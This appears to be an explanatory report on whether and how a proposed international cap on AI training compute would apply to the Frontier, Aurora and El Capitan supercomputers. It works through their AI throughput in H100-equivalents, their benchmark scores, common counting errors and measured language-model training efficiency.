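# Exascale supercomputers at US national laboratories under an international cap on AI training

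## The three exascale machines and what a training cap would limit

Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne in Illinois and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore in California are supercomputers at US Department of Energy national laboratories. The department bought them to simulate physical systems such as supernovae, reactors and ageing nuclear warheads. All three are exascale, meaning they can do at least a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second. Most of that speed comes from accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel and can also train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. If states agreed to cap AI training, they would therefore have to decide whether to shut down, monitor or exempt these machines, which exist for science and weapons work. An exemption would free named machines or uses from the cap, its monitoring, or both.

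### Who owns the machines and who may use them

Frontier is the oldest of the three. It entered the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in first place in June 2022, and Campus Technology's *Not Lonely at the Top* (2022) calls it the first machine to demonstrate true exascale speed. According to FORNL, a site about the laboratory, full operations began in April 2023 with more than 1,200 scientific users. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine around AMD accelerators. Frontier belongs to the department's Office of Science, which funds civilian research, and the contractor UT-Battelle manages the laboratory.

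Aurora has the same parent office, but its chips come from Intel. Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025. insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* lists cosmology, drug discovery and nuclear energy among its fields of research, but AI was part of the plan from the start. Rick Stevens, an associate director of the laboratory, said in the article that "a big target for Aurora is training large language models for science", and named a project, AuroraGPT, that was already building one.

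Outside researchers can get time on both Frontier and Aurora. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2023), which runs Frontier, gives 60 per cent of its hours to INCITE, an annual competition for very large projects. Up to 30 per cent goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, which serves the department's own priorities, and the director allocates the remaining 10 per cent. INCITE also covers Aurora. It accepts researchers from around the world, according to ADMIN Magazine's *DOE’s 2024 INCITE Program Is Accepting Proposals*, and its call for 2026 lists AI among the eligible fields, as Teknovation.biz reported. Users pay nothing if they publish their results in the open literature. Fuson (2023), in *Welcome to the August 2023 Frontier Training Workshop*, adds that users must pay the full cost of proprietary work.

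A team that wins the competition must pass further checks before it can log in. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility puts each approved project through an export-control review, which checks whether the work will use or generate sensitive or proprietary data. The team's institution must sign a user agreement, the lead researcher must approve every account, and foreign nationals go through a personnel check that takes 15 to 35 days. These steps test scientific merit, data sensitivity and identity, but none of them limits how much AI training a project may do. An inspector could still use the records they create, because the facility allots time in node-hours (a node is one server, with its processors, accelerators and network links) and ties every hour to a named project.

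El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. It lets the agency judge whether warheads remain safe and reliable "without the need to resume underground nuclear testing", an NNSA official said in Nextgov/FCW's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD supplied the machine, as they did Frontier. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) unveiled it in November 2024 and dedicated it in January 2025 (LLNL, 2025). According to Salem's *Wrap up* (2024), officials expected to move it to the classified network in mid-March 2025.

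The public can apply for time on the other two machines but not on El Capitan. It is in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Secure Computing Facility, which NNSA prepared to provide exascale computing to its three laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Before the classified work began, researchers used El Capitan for a prize-winning tsunami-warning system (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Researchers doing open science now have Tuolumne, a sister system with about a tenth of El Capitan's speed.

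El Capitan does AI work as well as simulation. *Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025), a talk by the head of the team that prepares software for the machine, lists AI training among the needs that led NNSA to exascale computing. One project she presents, ICECap, looks for better designs for fusion experiments. A small AI model inside the simulation code speeds up each run, and a machine-learning program then picks the designs to simulate next. At the machine's dedication, officials also expected to study how language models could function in national security settings. A treaty clause that exempted El Capitan as a simulation machine would therefore contradict its operators' own description of its uses.

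### How a language model learns, and why these machines suit the job

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The numbers start out close to random. During training, the computer takes in a batch of text and predicts each next token. It then measures how far off the predictions were, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and shifts them all slightly in that direction. It repeats this with new batches for billions or trillions of tokens.

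Pretraining applies this process to a new model from scratch. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, when the model acquires its basic abilities. Post-training is any later training of an existing model, for instance to make it follow instructions or reason through mathematics.

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers in large grids. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

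total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Each token requires about two operations per parameter for the prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more for the correction, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or a whole machine in operations per second. It is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations, because press reports write "exaflops" for speed and AI papers sometimes write "FLOPs" for a total. A limit on either quantity does not limit the other.

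The usual yardstick for AI hardware is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Its peak throughput, the highest speed the hardware could reach, is about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and one H100-equivalent is that much throughput on any make of chip. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data, memory and one another. Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that goes to useful arithmetic. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, a single H100 would need 4.8 years for the 6 × 10^22 FLOP run above, and a thousand H100s at the same utilisation would need 42 hours.

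Training at scale requires accelerators with a fast network between them, so a thousand chips in a thousand separate offices would not be enough. After each batch, the chips have to pool their corrections before any of them can continue. A large model also does not fit in one chip's memory, so several chips each hold a part and pass intermediate results back and forth many times a second.

To run simulations, the laboratories bought much the same hardware that language-model training needs. A physics code divides space into small zones, gives each accelerator a block of them, and advances time in short steps. At every step, neighbouring blocks exchange the values at their borders. Hill shows one El Capitan calculation, of a tin particle striking a tin surface, with 250 billion zones spread over 2,048 nodes. Such simulations, like language-model training, need fast arithmetic on big arrays,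 plenty of memory close to the processor, and a network that keeps thousands of chips synchronized. Each of the three machines has between about 38,000 and 64,000 accelerators.

Simulation and training differ in how many bits they use to hold each number. Simulations mostly use 64 bits (FP64), because a rounding error can grow over millions of time steps. Training can use less precise numbers, mostly of 16 bits (FP16, or BF16, which gives up some precision to cover a wider range) or 8 bits (FP8), and accelerators process these several times faster. The TOP500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, so its figures are a poor guide to AI capacity. A drafter who compared Frontier's 1.1 exaflops on the 2022 list with the 16-bit rating of a commercial cluster would make Frontier look several times weaker than it is.

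### A cap on training and a cap on hardware

Proposals to limit AI computing take two forms, which would affect a weapons laboratory very differently. A training cap limits the total FLOP that one training run may use. A cluster cap limits the FLOP/s or size of connected hardware that may exist or run without monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

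At the sustained speed Hill gives, 1.742 exaFLOP/s, El Capitan performs about 10^24 operations in a week of simulation, as many as the draft would allow in a single training run. None of them would count toward the training cap, because the simulation doesn't train a model. The cluster cap would apply from the day the machine was switched on, whatever it was running, because El Capitan fills a hall and the threshold is only 16 H100s, which fit in a couple of servers.

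One reason to limit hardware as well as training is that inspectors can count chips, whereas a total of FLOP leaves no trace that an outsider can see. The other is breakout time, the time a state would need to complete prohibited training after abandoning the agreement. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would take 29 days. Large machines shorten breakout time even when they stand idle or do permitted work. They also create a risk of diversion, the use of an exempt machine for prohibited training.

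An exemption would therefore serve a different purpose under each rule. Under a training cap, El Capitan's warhead simulations would need no exemption, but a science model on Aurora might if it grew large enough. Under a cluster cap, the problem is monitoring. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which the United States would be very unlikely to grant to foreign inspectors inside a classified weapons facility.

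A training cap also has to define what counts as one run. If a laboratory downloads a published model and post-trains it, the cap could count only the new FLOP or add those already used to train the model, which could put a modest project over the limit. A similar question has come up in Washington over AI regulation. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, claims that the AI company Anthropic is lobbying for a bill that would regulate models from 10^25 FLOP upwards, and objects that a start-up that only fine-tuned such a model would presumably inherit every obligation. The threshold he describes would determine whom the law regulates and would not forbid any training.

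### The case for caps, and why none is in force

The argument for a cap starts from the possibility that AI far more capable than people could escape human control. Scher and colleagues hold that developers are not on track to solve this problem before such systems arrive, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. AI progress comes from more computation and better algorithms, and a cap targets computation because it is much easier to police. AI chips are expensive, specialised products of a concentrated supply chain, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues also think a halt would reduce the risks of misuse and of conflict between states, so people who doubt the extinction argument might still support it.

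They concede two weaknesses. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they set the threshold low. Algorithms also keep improving, so a run of 10^24 FLOP yields a better model each year. They would therefore restrict some research too, but limits on research are far harder to verify than a chip count.

Others share the worry but oppose the proposed remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want a law to slow the field, and he would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards than limit computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values. The choice matters a good deal for national laboratories because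 regulators can apply a compute limit to a supercomputer from its specifications, before it has trained anything, while a capability threshold would affect Frontier or Aurora only once someone had used them to build a model worth testing.

As of early December 2026, neither kind of compute cap appears to be in force anywhere, and no agreement on one looks close. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it remains a proposal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Britain hopes that the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The principles its prime minister has set out so far concern control, transparency and independent verification, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham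 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* mentions no compute limit among them. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He and President Xi agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement includes this understanding. US and Chinese officials had also discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents since September, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A treaty that sent inspectors to count chips in each other's laboratories would require far more of both governments than these measures.

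## Counting the AI throughput of Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

To apply a cluster cap to the three machines, a drafter needs a comparable figure for each. Public specifications are enough to work one out. Count the accelerators, look up the maker's peak throughput for one of them in a stated number format, multiply the two, and divide by the peak of an H100 in the same format:

H100-equivalents = accelerators × 16-bit peak per accelerator ÷ 989 trillion FLOP/s.

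By the usual published count, Frontier has 9,408 nodes with four AMD MI250X accelerators each, or 37,632 accelerators in all. AMD rates the MI250X at 383 trillion FLOP/s in both FP16 and BF16, which gives Frontier a total of 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 14,600 H100-equivalents.

AMD also calculates its peak figure by multiplication. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputers, lists an MI250X as having 880 matrix cores, which are circuits that multiply small grids of numbers. Each core can do 256 16-bit operations per clock cycle, and AMD assumes the chip's maximum clock speed of 1,700 MHz. Multiplying 880 by 256 by 1.7 billion gives 383 trillion operations per second. Real training achieves only part of this, but the peak suits a treaty because it depends only on the hardware, so an operator can't lower it by writing poor software or leaving the machine idle.

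### Peak throughput of each machine

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | AMD MI250X | Intel Data Center GPU Max | AMD MI300A |
| Nodes × accelerators per node | 9,408 × 4 | 10,624 × 6 | 11,136 × 4 |
| Accelerators | 37,632 | 63,744 | 44,544 |
| FP64 peak per accelerator (trillion FLOP/s) | 47.9 | 52 | 62.7, including CPU cores |
| FP16/BF16 peak per accelerator (trillion FLOP/s) | 383 | about 839 | 980.6 |
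| FP8 peak per accelerator (trillion FLOP/s) | no FP8 mode | no FP8 mode | 1,961.2 |
| 16-bit peak of the machine (FLOP/s) | 1.44 × 10^19 | 5.35 × 10^19 | 4.37 × 10^19 |
| H100-equivalents | 14,600 | 54,000 | 44,200 |

The 16-bit and FP8 ratings of the AMD chips come from AMD's data sheet for the accelerator family. El Capitan's accelerator count comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its FP64 figure per accelerator is the laboratory's peak for the whole machine, 2,792.9 petaFLOP/s, divided by that count. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026), a study by Intel and Argonne staff, gives Aurora's node and accelerator counts. Together the three machines provide about 113,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 5 per cent of the 2.1 million that ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives for the two largest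 commercial AI sites.

Aurora's figure is the least certain of the three. It rests on Intel's nominal ratings, which assume the chip's top clock speed. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts Aurora's FP64 peak at 1.98 exaFLOP/s, or 31 trillion FLOP/s for each of its 63,744 accelerators, which is about 60 per cent of Intel's rating of 52 trillion. The most likely explanation is that the accelerators can't hold their top clock speed under heavy arithmetic within the machine's power limits. If the same reduction applied to 16-bit work, Aurora would have about 32,000 H100-equivalents, and El Capitan, which shows no such gap, would be the largest of the three. A treaty that used makers' ratings would probably overcount Aurora, but both sides could look the ratings up.

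A supercomputer's TOP500 rank, which is based on a 64-bit test, can be a poor guide to its AI capacity. Microsoft's Eagle, ranked seventh, has 14,400 H100s, judging by its listed core count. Frontier scores 2.4 times as high as Eagle on the 64-bit test, but the two have almost the same 16-bit throughput because AMD built Frontier's MI250X chips with unusually strong 64-bit arithmetic.

The comparison changes again at 8 bits. The H100 and El Capitan's MI300A both run roughly twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit, so El Capitan is still worth about 44,000 H100s. Frontier and Aurora have no FP8 mode, so against H100s training in FP8, Frontier would be worth about 7,300 and Aurora about 27,000. If a treaty fixed the conversion in 16-bit while commercial developers moved to smaller formats, it would overstate the size of Frontier and Aurora relative to commercial clusters.

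### What the machines have scored on benchmarks

Two standard tests measure speeds that can be compared with the calculated peaks. High Performance Linpack (HPL), which determines the TOP500 ranking, times a machine as it solves N linear equations in N unknowns with 64-bit arithmetic. The solution takes about (2/3)N³ operations, and the score is the number of operations divided by the running time. In the Aurora run that Goto and colleagues describe, N was 28.8 million, so the solution took about 1.6 × 10^22 operations. At the reported speed, the run would have lasted a little over four hours.

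HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version, solves the same kind of problem mostly in smaller number formats. On Aurora, the accelerators do most of the arithmetic in BF16, which gives a rough answer. The CPUs then repeatedly calculate in FP64 how far off this answer is and correct it, until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. A BF16 number takes a quarter of the memory of an FP64 number, so Aurora could hold a problem with N of 57.7 million in much the same space, about 6.6 petabytes. The run took about three hours and completed about 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

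| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL, November 2026 (exaFLOP/s) | 1.353 | 1.012 | 1.809 |
| HPL-MxP, June 2026 (exaFLOP/s) | 11.4 | 11.6 | 16.7 |
| HPL-MxP as a share of 16-bit peak | 79% | 22% | 38% |
| Power (megawatts) | 24.6 | 38.7 | 29.7 |

The HPL scores and power figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), which covers the November list. The HPL-MxP scores appear in TOP500's June edition. The HPL scores are the same in both lists. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) reported El Capitan's last new HPL score, 1.809 exaFLOP/s, up from 1.742 at its debut. Much of that gain came from running more of the machine, since the listed core counts imply about 43,800 accelerators in the earlier run and 45,000 in the later one.

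Aurora's calculated peak 16-bit throughput is 3.7 times Frontier's, but the two machines score almost the same on HPL-MxP. The clock-speed problem described above may explain part of this discrepancy. With the discounted peak, Aurora's share in the table would rise from 22 to about 37 per cent, close to El Capitan's. Software may also explain part of it, because Goto and colleagues tuned Aurora during limited periods on the full machine and could rarely test one setting at a time. The scores alone do not show how much each cause contributes.

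Power figures provide a rough check on a declared accelerator count. An MI250X draws at most 560 watts, so 37,632 of them would use about 21 megawatts. Frontier drew 24.6 megawatts on HPL, which leaves a plausible remainder for its CPUs, memory and network. But power is a poor measure of AI throughput. Frontier draws more than four-fifths as much power as El Capitan and has a third of its 16-bit peak, so a cap in megawatts would be far stricter on Frontier relative to its throughput. Drafters of such a cap would also have to specify which power reading counts, since Lockwood gives El Capitan about 30 megawatts during HPL and 34.8 at peak.

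### Why neither benchmark measures language-model training

HPL-MxP and AI training share an important operation, the multiplication of large matrices of low-precision numbers. A machine that scored badly on HPL-MxP would probably train badly too, but the score doesn't measure how fast the machine would train a language model. The HPL score is an even weaker guide to training speed. The press has nevertheless treated HPL-MxP as a test of AI, and TechSpot called Aurora the world's fastest AI supercomputer because of its HPL-MxP score.

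The main reason is that both tests let the operator choose a problem that suits the machine. As the problem grows, arithmetic increases faster than the data that nodes must exchange, so operators pick the largest problem that fits in memory, and the accelerators are idle for less of the time. Goto and colleagues measured the reverse effect near the end of each HPL run, when little of the problem remains and communication takes up a growing share of the time. A developer training a language model can similarly use a larger batch of text per step, but beyond a certain size, additional text improves the model very little. The nodes must also combine their updates to the model after every batch for weeks, whereas the benchmark ends after a few hours.

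Benchmark software can also use methods that training can't. Aurora's runs pass data between nodes through the CPUs' memory and leave some of the calculation to the CPUs. Language-model training does nearly all its arithmetic on the accelerators and doesn't need the benchmark's final 64-bit correction. Some of these differences favour training, so a training program could in principle exceed the HPL-MxP score, particularly on Aurora, where the score is far below the peak.

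A drafter cannot convert HPL scores to AI throughput with a fixed multiplier, because the ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL varies between machines. On TOP500's June list, the ratio is 8.4 for Frontier, 9.6 for El Capitan and 11.5 for Aurora. It is 3.6 for LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the ranking, which has no accelerators, and 24.4 for a SoftBank system with recent Nvidia chips. El Capitan's ratio is based on the older HPL score and would be 9.2 with the current one.

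### Common counting errors

The largest error for Frontier is to count each accelerator twice. An MI250X is one package with two compute dies, and each die appears to the operating system as a separate GPU, as Lockwood explains. AMD's (2022) slides from the Hot Chips conference show that each die also has its own 64 gigabytes of memory. A Frontier node therefore lists eight GPUs, and the whole machine appears to have 75,264. Multiplying that by 383 trillion gives 29,100 H100-equivalents, exactly twice the right answer, because 383 trillion is the rating of the full package. An inspector can count either packages at 383 trillion each or dies at 191.5 trillion each.

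El Capitan's processors and memory can also be double-counted. Each MI300A combines 24 CPU cores and a GPU in one package, with one pool of memory for both. TOP500 describes the machine as having EPYC processors and MI300A accelerators, which suggests two sets of chips, but both are in the same 44,544 packages. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 512 GiB of GPU memory per node and 512 GiB of node memory, but these are the same 512 GiB. Adding them would make it seem that the machine could hold a model twice as large as it can. On Frontier and Aurora, the CPUs have their own memory.

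Node counts vary with the source and the date. El Capitan has at least three:

| Source of the count | Nodes | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's accelerator total, divided by four | 11,136 | 44,544 | 44,200 |
| Lockwood, as of November 2025 | 11,264 | 45,056 | 44,700 |
| Laboratory's stated node total, times four | 11,520 | 46,080 | 45,700 |

The laboratory's page gives both the smallest and the largest of these counts. Its core and memory totals support the smallest, because 44,544 packages with 24 CPU cores each make exactly the 1,069,056 cores listed, and 11,136 nodes with 512 GiB each make exactly the memory total. According to Lockwood, the count grew to 11,264 nodes because of an 88th cabinet. He thinks this cabinet was originally a test system and assumes it holds 128 nodes like the others.

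Frontier has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The core count on the TOP500 implies 9,604 nodes, which would raise the machine from 14,600 to 14,900 H100-equivalents. For both machines the disagreement is no more than about 3 per cent, far too little to change whether either machine exceeds any plausible cap. In an inspection, however, a few hundred unexplained accelerators might look like concealment. A treaty annex could avoid this by stating the accelerator model, the number of packages, the date of the count, and whether login nodes, test systems and spares are included.

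Benchmark runs can also cause confusion because they rarely use every node. Aurora's HPL score came from 9,234 of its 10,624 nodes, and its HPL-MxP score came from 9,500. TOP500 lists the HPL score beside a core count for all 10,624 nodes, so dividing the score by that count would make each accelerator look about 13 per cent slower than it was in the test.

Finally, press releases and news reports often give "AI exaflops" without a number format. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists Lux, a newer machine at Oak Ridge, at 317 petaFLOP/s in FP64, 20 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 40 exaFLOP/s in FP4, a 4-bit format. A reader who mistook the FP4 figure for a 16-bit one would think Lux nearly as large as El Capitan. Lux has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Frontier, assuming the usual two-to-one ratio between FP8 and 16-bit speed. Even "16-bit"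 can be too vague. AMD's slides for the MI100, the chip before the MI250X, give 184.6 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and half that in BF16.

Makers also quote peak speeds "with sparsity", a feature that doubles the rated speed by skipping some multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Ordinary language-model training doesn't use it. AMD advertised the MI300X accelerator as having 13.7 times the peak AI performance of the MI250X, but that compares the new chip's FP8 speed with sparsity to the old chip's FP16 speed without it. In FP16 without sparsity, the ratio is 3.4. The MI300A's data sheet can also mislead, because 1,961.2 trillion is both the chip's FP8 rating and its FP16 rating with sparsity. Comparing that number with the H100's 989 trillion would give El Capitan about 88,000 H100-equivalents, twice its real total.

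## How much of that throughput language-model training has obtained

Language-model training on parts of Frontier has reached between 22 and 41 per cent of those parts' peak 16-bit throughput, and the share falls as a run uses more of the machine. No one appears to have published a language-model test on all of Frontier. There is less evidence for Aurora and almost none for El Capitan. The main Frontier figures come from *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) and from a later, larger test. Both tests ran only enough steps to measure speed, so neither produced a finished model.

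### Why one model has to occupy many chips

Training a model takes much more memory than storing its parameters. Dash and colleagues count 14 bytes per parameter: two for the 16-bit value used in the arithmetic, four for a more precise copy, four for the latest correction, and four for a running average of past corrections. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 14 terabytes. Each of the two dies in a Frontier accelerator has 64 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least 219 dies.

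That is a minimum, because training software must also store intermediate results. Balaprakash (2024), a co-author of the study, gives 20 bytes per parameter and 313 dies in later slides, and the study's introduction gives 24 bytes. Lockwood, in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, notes that the study does not explain the difference between 14 and 24.

Programmers have several ways to spread training over many chips, and large runs combine them. In plain data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different portion of the text, and the groups average their corrections to the model after each batch. This speeds up training but doesn't help when a copy is too large to fit on one chip.

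Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips must combine their results before the next layer can start. Because this happens at every layer in both the forward and backward passes, tensor parallelism works well only over very fast links. Dash and colleagues kept it within a single node of eight dies, and even there, dividing a small model more finely slowed its training.

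Pipeline parallelism divides the model between layers. One chip holds the first few layers and passes its output to the chip that holds the next few. To keep all of them busy, the software cuts each batch into micro-batches and feeds them in one after another, but the later chips still wait at the start of a batch and the earlier ones wait at the end. With p stages and m micro-batches,

idle time ÷ working time ≈ (p − 1) ÷ m.

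The trillion-parameter test had 64 stages and 1,600 micro-batches, so the idle time was about 4 per cent of the working time. With only 64 micro-batches, the idle time would have been 98 per cent, and the run would have taken almost twice as long.

Sharded data parallelism saves memory by having each chip permanently store only a slice of the model while processing its own text. Just before computing a layer, each chip collects the missing slices of that layer from the others, then deletes them afterward. This increases network traffic. Dash and colleagues used the most limited version, which shards only the running averages.

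The trillion-parameter model used eight dies in each tensor group and 64 groups in the pipeline, so one copy took 512 dies, or 64 nodes. Up to six copies ran side by side using data parallelism.

### The trillion-parameter test on Frontier

| Model size (parameters) | Speed per die (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak | Largest scaling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 | 38.4% | none reported |
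| 175 billion | 69.2 | 36.1% | 1,024 dies |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 | 32.0% | 3,072 dies |

The shares are relative to a peak of 191.5 trillion FLOP/s per die. The team tested weak scaling, in which the batch of text grows with the number of dies so that each die keeps the same amount of work. Speed per die did not fall as the trillion-parameter run grew from 1,024 to 3,072 dies. The team also tested strong scaling, in which the batch stays fixed and each die gets less work as dies are added. In that test, efficiency fell to 87 per cent at 3,072 dies.

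The headline measurement for the largest model lasted ten steps. The abstract of a later version of *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* says the models ran for "only tens of iterations instead of training till completion". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big* says the tests used about 100 million tokens over a few hours. Training a trillion-parameter model on that much text would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A full run on 20 trillion tokens would take 200,000 times as much.

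Dash and colleagues ran their trillion-parameter model on 384 of Frontier's 9,408 nodes, about 4 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier trained a ChatGPT-sized large language model* said that Frontier had trained the model on only 8 per cent of its accelerators, and Data Center Knowledge's *AI's New Frontier* (2024) gave the same percentage. Lockwood objected at the time that nobody had trained such a model, because the team had only passed some data through one to see how fast it ran. Tom's Hardware got 8 per cent by mistakenly dividing 3,072 dies by 37,888 accelerators. Dash and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "GPU" they mean a die, so their 3,072 GPUs are 1,536 accelerators.

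The difference matters to anyone who wants to extrapolate to the full machine. A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the example in the study's abstract, would take

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

At 61.2 trillion FLOP/s each, 3,072 dies deliver 1.88 × 10^17 FLOP/s and would need about 20 years to finish the training run. All 75,264 dies would deliver 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s and finish in about 300 days, if efficiency held. Taking the 8 per cent figure at face value would double that estimate to about 600 days. Lockwood's rough estimates are too short because he assumes that every die runs at full peak. He gives up to 146 days on all of Frontier for a model of this size trained on 30 trillion tokens, but at the measured speed it would take about 450 days.

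Efficiency would probably fall in a run that used all of Frontier. In the layout that Dash and colleagues tested, the machine has room for 147 copies of the model. If each copy kept its 1,600 samples of 2,048 tokens, one batch would contain about 480 million tokens. The largest batch they knew of for training an openly released model was 16 million tokens. They write that models learn less well with very large batches, and that this is a major obstacle to using much of Frontier for one run.

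The alternative is to hold the batch at about 8,000 samples, or 16 million tokens. Each copy would then receive about 54 samples, too few to fill a 64-stage pipeline. By the formula above, idle time would rise to 117 per cent of working time, utilisation would drop from 32 to roughly 15 per cent, and the 300 days would double. A better layout, for example one with fewer pipeline stages, could recover some of the lost utilisation.

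Good layouts are hard to find. When Dash and colleagues automatically searched combinations of settings for the 175-billion-parameter model, many trials crashed, mostly because they ran out of memory. Micro-batch size affected speed most, followed by the degree of tensor parallelism. Lockwood considers the recipe routine for AI companies but useful to scientists, and can imagine an inexperienced Frontier user leaving the accelerators idle 90 per cent of the time. A project's node-hours therefore set only an upper limit on the training it has done.

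### A test on 44 per cent of Frontier

*Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger run. The team's open-source training software, AxoNN, reached 1.381 exaFLOP/s in BF16 with a 320-billion-parameter model on 32,768 dies, which make up 4,096 nodes, or 44 per cent of Frontier. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Gordon Bell Prize nomination recognizes efforts to train extreme-scale large language models* gives the size as about 16,000 GPUs because the laboratory counts whole accelerators rather than dies. The computing time came through the INCITE competition.

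| Dies | Share of Frontier | Model (parameters) | Speed (petaFLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.7% | 5 billion | 40 | 41.1% |
| 4,096 | 5.4% | 40 billion | 296 | 37.6% |
| 8,192 | 10.9% | 80 billion | 571 | 36.3% |
| 16,384 | 21.8% | 160 billion | 1,020 | 32.4% |
| 32,768 | 43.5% | 320 billion | 1,381 | 22.0% |

The share of peak throughput falls slowly as runs grow to about a tenth of the machine. The last doubling of the hardware raised the speed by only 35 per cent, which the paper attributes to growing communication overhead. The largest run used a batch of 16.8 million tokens, close to what developers use, so it is a better guide to a real full-machine run than a test in which the batch grows without limit. At 22 per cent of peak, all of Frontier would take about 440 days to complete the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run. The trend in the table suggests that the share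 on the full machine would be lower still.

These percentages may also overstate useful work. Singh and colleagues used activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This adds about a third to the arithmetic, which the 6-FLOP rule excludes. They estimate that training the 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens with 8,192 dies would take 25.5 days. By the 6-FLOP rule, that run needs 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 436 petaFLOP/s, which is about three-quarters of the 571 petaFLOP/s in the table. The recalculation would explain the difference almost exactly.

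Dash and colleagues also used checkpointing, and they report all the operations the hardware performed, including repeated ones, so their 300 days may be closer to 400. A treaty annex that set a standard utilisation figure would have to specify whether repeated arithmetic counts.

The AxoNN projections for a 640-billion-parameter model are harder to trust. The paper claims more than 90 per cent strong-scaling efficiency for it, but the estimated training time falls from 14 years on 512 dies to 15 months on 8,192, an efficiency of about 70 per cent. At 15 months, useful arithmetic would also be only about 12 per cent of peak.

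### Aurora and El Capitan

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on language-model training on Aurora. The Intel team trained two smaller models to completion, then tested how far a much larger one would scale. The larger model has 220 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for any one token, because a router sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The team spread the experts over the 12 tiles of a node (each Aurora accelerator has two tiles, much like Frontier's dies) and the layers over eight nodes.

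Vooturi and colleagues increased the run from 384 to 12,288 tiles, or 1,024 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes. At the largest size, each tile still ran at about 90 per cent of its original rate. This figure measures scaling rather than utilisation, and a program that uses little of each chip's capacity can still scale perfectly. Vooturi and colleagues do not give a share of peak throughput. The batch also grew with the number of tiles, which makes good scaling easier.

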